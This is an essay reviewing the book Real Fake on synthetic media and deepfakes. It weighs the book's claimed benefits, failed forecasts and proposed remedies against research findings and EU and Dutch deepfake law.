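Most of the benefits in Part 3 come from the same drop in cost. The work of a YouTuber called Shamook, which *Real Fake* cites, is a strong example of amateur creativity. He used deepfake software to redo the young Luke Skywalker in the *Star Wars* series *The Mandalorian*. Many fans preferred his version to the studio's, and the effects company Industrial Light & Magic later hired him.

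Virtual presenters save companies the cost of filming and can deliver one script in many languages without a studio or an actor. Examples in the sources include a digital copy of the chief economist of the Swiss bank UBS, a prototype by Reuters and the company Synthesia for automated video reports, and Nestlé's virtual woman who answers questions about baking cookies.

Virtual influencers are invented characters with social media accounts. The best known, Lil Miquela, is a computer-generated 19-year-old who has promoted Prada and released a single on Spotify. Duivestein explains that marketers like such characters because they are easier to control than real people and less likely to embarrass a brand. The benefit to followers is less clear. Duivestein trusts young people to cope because they grew up with manipulated media and have "a good bullshit detector", but the experiments on detection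 give little support for his confidence.

The most ambitious benefit is empathy. In the foreword, Keen says that the virtual-reality film *Travelling While Black* lets viewers experience what it feels like to be black in a historically racist society. The film places them in a Washington restaurant, where they listen to black Americans talk about the dangers of travelling under segregation. It can move people, but after twenty minutes a white viewer still doesn't know what a lifetime of racism is like.

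Research supports a weaker claim. Alison Jane Martingano and colleagues (2021) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that virtual reality increased compassionate feelings but didn't make people better at understanding another person's perspective. Virtual reality also worked no better than cheaper methods, such as reading about someone and imagining their life. *Travelling While Black* is also a filmed documentary, so AI contributes little to any good it does.

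### The Bruce Willis advertisement

The commercial benefits of deepfakes look straightforward. In 2021 the Russian telephone company MegaFon wanted a commercial with Bruce Willis as John McClane, his character in the *Die Hard* films, and the producers put his face on a local actor. This gave MegaFon its star and earned Willis one to two million dollars, by van Doorn and colleagues' estimate. Hardly anybody could have mistaken the action-comedy commercial for news footage.

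Accounts differed on what he had sold. In March 2022 his family announced that he was giving up acting because of aphasia, a language disorder. That September, newspapers reported that he had sold the rights to his face to Deepcake, the company behind the commercial. His representatives told the BBC that he had no partnership or agreement with Deepcake. The company agreed that he still owned the rights to his face, but maintained that he had consented to a "digital twin".

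These statements can all be true if the agreement covered only the one advertisement and was made through someone else. But much of the world believed for several days that a sick man had sold the rights to his face, until his representatives corrected this. "Real Fake" presents the deal as a fee in exchange for a convenience. A digital double also raises questions that are harder than the technical ones, about who may use it next, for how long, and who decides once the person no longer can. The book's brief account of the commercial doesn't raise them.

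### NFTs, the metaverse and other forecasts

The authors also expected non-fungible tokens, or NFTs, to bring creators new income. An NFT is a blockchain entry that names one person as the owner of a digital item, though anyone can still copy the item. Keen reports that Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, sold an NFT of the web's original source code for $5.4 million, and he reads the price as a sign that people long for the authentic. It could also have been a sign of a bubble. NFT prices collapsed in 2022, well before the authors conceded that crypto art had faded.

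In 2021 van Doorn wrote that the metaverse was on its way, "slowly, slowly, slowly, but surely". He gave no date, which makes the forecast hard to refute, but the companies that inspired the excitement have since scaled back their plans. Microsoft closed its virtual meeting place, AltspaceVR, in 2023. Meta, formerly Facebook, reported an operating loss of $17.7 billion in 2024 for the division that makes its headsets and virtual worlds. In early 2026 it cut about a tenth of the division's jobs and shifted money towards smart glasses. Fortnite and Roblox still attract huge numbers of players, as they did before Facebook promised a metaverse.

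Pepping (2022), in *ISSUE #63*, also listed Web3 and DAOs among the book's subjects. Web3 was a plan to rebuild the internet around blockchains, and DAOs are organizations that run on blockchain rules and members' votes. Neither has become part of most people's lives. The authors did much better on the technology itself, correctly predicting that AI would let anyone shape images, sound and text at will. They were wrong mainly about the businesses that investors were promoting in 2021. They didn't foresee ChatGPT, which they credit with making the book a bestseller.

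The authors' forecast of new income for creators also came true in a way they didn't advertise. *Hoe een Nederlands netwerk anoniem rijk wordt met AI-video's vol misleiding*, Thomas's November 2026 investigation for the Dutch programme Pointer, describes a network of mostly young Dutch people who run anonymous YouTube channels with AI and cheap freelancers. One said a few people had earned €100,000 a month from videos about American politics while everyone was "uploading nonsense". He described his own videos to Pointer as political commentary and satire. Another recommended making videos for both Trump's and Kamala Harris's supporters, since there was money in both.

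Three Dutchmen who had taken the same course in running such channels were behind hundreds of videos promoting independence for the Canadian province of Alberta. A Canadian journalist told Pointer that the videos had reached 40 million people and contained a lot of misinformation. The Alberta channels hired actors as presenters. A channel about pensions used an AI-generated expert called Patrick Maas, who is named Klaus Hoffman in German and Gerald Whitlock in English. Whitlock supposedly spent forty years in the pensions business. Viewers can buy a bundle of AI-written books for €179.

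### The same tools for both

Gerald Whitlock and the digital economist at UBS are much the same product, a cheap way to deliver a script. The important difference is that a real economist stands behind the UBS one. In an example from the book's sources, voice cloning gave the actor Val Kilmer a version of the voice he had lost to throat cancer. It also let criminals imitate the voice of DeStefano's daughter. The same software can put Willis into a commercial or a member of parliament into pornography. In these cases, consent and honest labelling separate the good uses from the bad ones, but the technology works equally well without either.

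Cheaper and better tools will therefore increase both the benefits and the harms, but for different people. The person who saves money on filming is seldom the one whose face ends up on MrDeepFakes. A net total of gains and losses would hide this, even if somebody could measure each. A fair comparison would also have to include what AI adds in each case. Willis could have flown to a film set, and fraudsters stole billions without deepfakes, but without AI a pensioner at home could hardly have made convincing sex videos of dozens of celebrities.

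Van Doorn and colleagues don't attempt such a comparison. They say the fit between synthetic media and people's innate playfulness is what "convinces us of the golden future for these technologies". That fit is a good reason to expect people to use the tools a great deal, but people also take readily to gambling, so it isn't a reason to expect good results. The authors' optimism is conditional on society guiding the technology within the right framework, so it depends heavily on the rules they propose.

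The 2024 introduction adds the ransom call, the fake bank executive, the New Hampshire calls and Trump's excuse as examples of the dangers. It also adds graduates thanking ChatGPT for their diplomas and AI that invents medicines as examples of the benefits. The passage about the golden future is almost unchanged.

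## The authors' recommendations and the book's reception

The optimism of *Real Fake* depends on the rules and remedies in Part 4, where van Doorn and colleagues recommend greater awareness of how media influence people, hopeful shared stories, ambitious public projects and a "reality ethics". In the preface, they say it is most crucial that people know how the technology is advancing and how to govern it.

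### Awareness and training

The authors use "awareness" to mean both spotting fakes and noticing how the technology changes people. They quote the media scholar John Culkin, who wrote that people shape their tools and the tools then shape them. An aware person, for example, notices that a face filter has changed what she expects to see in the mirror, even though she always knew she was using one.

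*The Synthetic Generation*, the third Digital Happiness report, argues that young people are better prepared for a world of fakes because they make media themselves. It describes them as sitting behind the screen, where older generations sat in front of it. The report also has a section headed "Easy to trick", and its authors warn that nobody can write a reliable biography of a generation that is still growing up.

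Training helps somewhat. For *Digital literacy interventions can boost humans in discerning deepfakes* (2025), Dominique Geissler, Claire Robertson and Stefan Feuerriegel tested five short lessons on 1,200 Americans. Some participants read a list of typical errors in AI-generated images or saw the errors pointed out in examples. Others played a detection game, practised with feedback or learned how AI generates such images. The lessons improved people's ability to recognize fakes by up to 13 percentage points, without making them more suspicious of real pictures.

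Suppose someone believes 70% of real pictures and 45% of fakes, and a lesson lowers the share of fakes she believes to 32%. If she sees equal numbers of each, real pictures rise from 61% to 69% of those she believes. That gain is worth a few minutes' work, but about three in ten of the pictures she believes are still fake.

Conversation may help people in reality bubbles more. The 2024 source list from Bot Uitgevers includes an experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in which about 2,200 Americans talked with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This fits Mercier and Sperber's view that people reason better when somebody argues back. But the list also includes a study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 was more persuasive in debates than human opponents when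 it had some personal information about the other side, an ability propagandists could also use.

### Restoration stories

The term "restoration story" comes from the British journalist George Monbiot, who set out the idea in his 2017 book *Out of the Wreckage* and a later TED talk. He argues that successful political movements tend to use the same plot, in which powerful and selfish forces have thrown the land into disorder and a hero fights them against the odds and restores order. Social democrats after the Depression cast the economic elite as the villains and an active state as the hero, while the neoliberals who followed cast the entrepreneur as the hero fighting an overbearing state. Monbiot thinks only another story can displace such a story, not facts alone. His own is about people's capacity for cooperation, which he wants communities to rebuild.

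This fits the authors' view of humans as storytellers, and it may explain why correcting falsehoods one by one often achieves little. But the plot works equally well for a false story. Supporters of Donald Trump who believed that a corrupt elite had stolen the 2020 election, and that patriots had to take the country back, also had a restoration story, but nobody had stolen the election. A restoration story therefore needs a check from outside the plot on whether the disorder is real and whether the villain caused it.

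In the 2024 introduction, the authors consider the need for a coherent story more important than the question of more or less regulation. They may be right about society in the long run, but the law matters more to a woman who finds her face in a pornographic video.

### Moonshots

*Real Fake* ends its final chapter with a section headed "Restoration stories of hope: More moonshots, please!" In his foreword, Keen connects this call with the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who wants governments to set bold public goals and organize investment around them, as the United States did with the Apollo programme. He suggests that virtual reality will free people from their bodies and so help them imagine moonshots against global warming and inequality.

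Mazzucato asks for much more than imagination. Mazzucato (2021), in *From moonshots to earthshots*, saw the pandemic as a chance to restore government that pursues missions in the public interest, after cuts to public services had made the damage worse. IEMA's *Shoot for the moon* adds that ministries and local authorities have to cooperate outside their usual territories, and that a problem like climate change requires more involvement from citizens than a flight to the moon did.

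The economist John Kay doubts that innovation works this way. He thinks most of it is piecemeal, with many developers making small improvements and only temporary winners. He observes that the great new field after the moon landing turned out to be information technology, which developed with little central direction.

The history of deepfakes mostly supports Kay, since hobbyists such as Shamook did much to improve face-swapping. Protection against fakes is a better candidate for a public mission. A camera can cryptographically sign a photograph so that anyone can later check where it came from and whether someone has altered it. But signatures are of little use unless makers of cameras and editing software, news agencies and social media companies all support the same standard. No single firm gains much by moving first, so a government could help by setting a deadline or buying only equipment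 that complies.

### What digital happiness means

The authors want synthetic media to serve "digital happiness", a term from their earlier reports. *The Happiness Advantage*, by Van Der Zwan, Van Doorn and colleagues, defines it as the degree to which a person sees digital technology as adding to their positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievements. These five elements come from the psychologist Martin Seligman. As SogetiLabs summarises van Doorn's view, happiness goes beyond pleasure to include being absorbed in an activity and feeling that one's life has meaning.

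Most of the report is written for companies. Van Der Zwan and colleagues describe a fireside meeting where a bank's managers talked about autonomy and compassion instead of technology. The managers listed situations in which the computer system blocks a customer's reasonable request, and looked for ways around them. They expected this to raise a score that measures customer loyalty. The report also cites estimates by the research firm Forrester of how much revenue companies would gain by improving customer experience by one point on a hundred-point scale. A mass-market car maker would gain $48.56 per customer, and a credit card company eight cents.

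This is sensible advice on customer service, but it works less well as a guide to deepfakes, because the person harmed is often not a customer. A face-swapping app could score highly with its users while ruining the lives of the people in their videos. The definition measures each person's happiness separately and gives no way to weigh the user's fun against the victim's distress.

It also depends on what people believe about the technology's effect on them, and they can be wrong. A committed QAnon follower might truthfully report excitement, absorption, new friends, a sense of purpose and pride in solving clues, which covers all five elements. In the same report, the authors cite Floridi's idea that happiness is the gradual fulfilment of hope, and they warn that hopes based on an illusion can create unhappiness. But this warning applies only once the illusion fails. If truth matters even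 when nobody discovers the illusion, digital happiness needs a separate rule about honesty.

### Reality ethics

Van Doorn and colleagues try to combine these ideas in reality ethics. A diagram near the end of the book connects it with clear rules of the game, clear responsibilities, digital happiness and well-being, and Homo Ludens, the playing human. The connection makes sense because if people are going to play with reality whatever anyone tells them, they need to know what is allowed, somebody has to answer for the damage, and the game should make people's lives better.

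Bot Uitgevers lists the chapter's sources, which add detail to these headings. One is *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long set of recommendations by the engineers' association IEEE that puts human well-being first. Another is a 2019 paper by Floridi and Josh Cowls, who reduced many existing codes of AI ethics to five principles. AI should do good, avoid harm, be fair and respect people's power to decide for themselves. It should also be explicable, meaning people can understand how it works and know who is responsible for it.

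The list also includes cases that involve no fakery, such as the 2020 protests by British students whose exam grades had been lowered by an algorithm. One speaker had lost her place at medical school. The authors' concern apparently extends to any software that determines what is accepted as true about a person.

A harder case on the list is *Roadrunner*, a 2021 documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain, who had died three years earlier. The director, Morgan Neville, used a computer-generated version of Bourdain's voice for a few lines. Bourdain had written the words but never recorded them, so the voice is an ectype, much like the Kennedy speech. The film didn't tell viewers which lines were synthetic, and many were angry when they learned about it from interviews. Neville said he had consulted Bourdain's circle, but Bourdain's former wife denied having approved.

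Floridi and Cowls's principle of explicability counts against the film, since viewers couldn't know what they were hearing. Happiness arguably counts in its favour, since the audience probably enjoyed it more before the news came out. "Clear responsibilities" suggests that Neville is responsible, but "clear rules" doesn't settle whether a widow, an estate or nobody can consent for a dead man. The framework can't decide such a case because its diagram neither ranks the values nor specifies who is entitled to speak.

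Keen's foreword mentions a more definite alternative. In *The Constitution of Knowledge*, the political writer Jonathan Rauch describes science, journalism and the courts as a system for settling disagreements about facts, in which nobody has the final say and nobody's claim counts for more because of who they are. These are recognizable rules, and institutions already enforce them, if imperfectly.

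Van Doorn and colleagues write that synthetic media can do good if people guide them by reality ethics, digital happiness "or something else". Leaving the choice of framework open is modest, but it also makes their forecast hard to test, because almost any bad outcome could be blamed on the wrong framework. Their advice is also "fuzzy on the details", a complaint that Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, made about big technology companies' calls for regulation in a *Financial Times* article the book cites.

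A company that took reality ethics seriously could ask every employee whose face or voice it copies to sign a contract that states the purpose and an end date. It could also label its virtual presenters, require staff to call back on a known number before making a payment requested by video, and appoint someone to deal with complaints. A ministry could fund the reporting point that women in the Dutch parliament have called for, with enough staff to get images removed quickly. These measures follow from consent, honesty and ordinary caution, and don't require a theory of happiness.

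### Binding rules

The authors have long accepted that the state has a role. Duivestein, van Doorn and Pepping (2020) listed five shifts that organizations should prepare for, the first being from laissez-faire to government intervention. Governments have since answered some of the questions that the diagram leaves open.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. This duty doesn't apply to a private person who makes a deepfake for fun. For plainly artistic or satirical works, a notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough. Companies that build the generators must also mark their output in a form that other software can detect, with a short grace period for systems already on the market. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover,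 whichever is higher.

An EU ban on "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs, and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material followed on 2 December 2026. The EU has decided that no label makes these products acceptable, which seems right, because marking a picture "artificial" does little for the person in it. The ban targets the tools and the companies behind them. It may do less about people who already have the software, so criminal law, which Dutch prosecutors are now using, remains important.

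Labels have limits even where deception is the problem. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Even after a specific warning that the video was fake, many participants, including some who believed the warning, still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt.

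A Dutch draft bill released for public consultation in 2025 would give people a right over deepfakes of themselves, similar to performers' rights in recordings of their work. This would help an actor in Bruce Willis's position stop a company from using his face without permission. It would also help people who aren't famous, whose faces have little commercial value but who can suffer just as much from a fake. They would still have to find the maker and perhaps go to court, which is slow and expensive.

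These laws are narrower than reality ethics. They don't try to make anyone happy or restore a society's relationship with reality. But they specify who must do what and by when, and the EU's rules also set penalties, so people can find out whether the laws work.

### Endorsements, sales and reviews

Most of the published praise for *Real Fake* comes from people who already knew its authors. Keen met them in Chicago during their research on digital happiness, gave them an advance copy of his book *How to Fix the Future*, and asked for their opinion. A few years later he wrote the foreword to *Real Fake*. George Colony, Forrester's chief executive, had spoken at one of their conferences and given them an interview. Van Der Zwan and colleagues thank both men in *The Happiness Advantage*.

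According to van Doorn, Colony was one of the first readers, and he wrote that the book "educates, terrifies, and stimulates simultaneously". Colony thinks synthetic media could bring "mayhem or happiness", a more balanced forecast than the authors' golden future. The other endorsements SogetiLabs collected are from B. Joseph Pine II, co-author of *The Experience Economy*, and Daisy Williams, a "virtual human", who calls it "An extremely authentic book!"

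In the 2024 introduction, the authors call *Echt Nep* a bestseller and say that the online bookshop Managementboek gave it "Evergreen" status, but they give no sales figures. The reissue suggests that the publisher saw continuing demand. The authors also mention that the comedian Arjen Lubach had an "Echt Nep" quiz on his television show and that the Dutch Month of History used the same words as its theme. Neither shows that the book had much influence, since "real" and "fake" are an obvious pair.

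Readers have left few ratings or reviews of "Real Fake". In September 2022 the Dutch edition had an average rating of 3.73 on one reader's online book list, which doesn't show how many people voted. Managementboek's page for the English edition has no reader reviews and lists the book under schoolbooks. The second-hand bookseller De Slegte has no ratings for it either.

Van Doorn discussed synthetic media on a podcast in May 2022, in de Gyor's *Interview with Menno Van Doorn about Synthetic Media*, but no independent full-length review of the book seems to have appeared, either in the Dutch newspapers and trade press or abroad.

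The closest thing to published criticism of *Real Fake* comes from the authors' own institute. In its summary of a later report, *The Great AI Experiment*, SogetiLabs writes that the metaverse caught on "many times slower than predicted" and that enthusiasm faded. The summary doesn't mention that *Real Fake* was also enthusiastic about the metaverse.

Newspapers rarely review trend books from company research institutes, and these authors reach much of their audience through talks, so the lack of reviews doesn't mean that the book is bad. But a critical reviewer might have asked who was supposed to enforce reality ethics. A reviewer who knew some history of photography would probably have noticed the mistake about the Grant picture before the authors repeated it in 2024.
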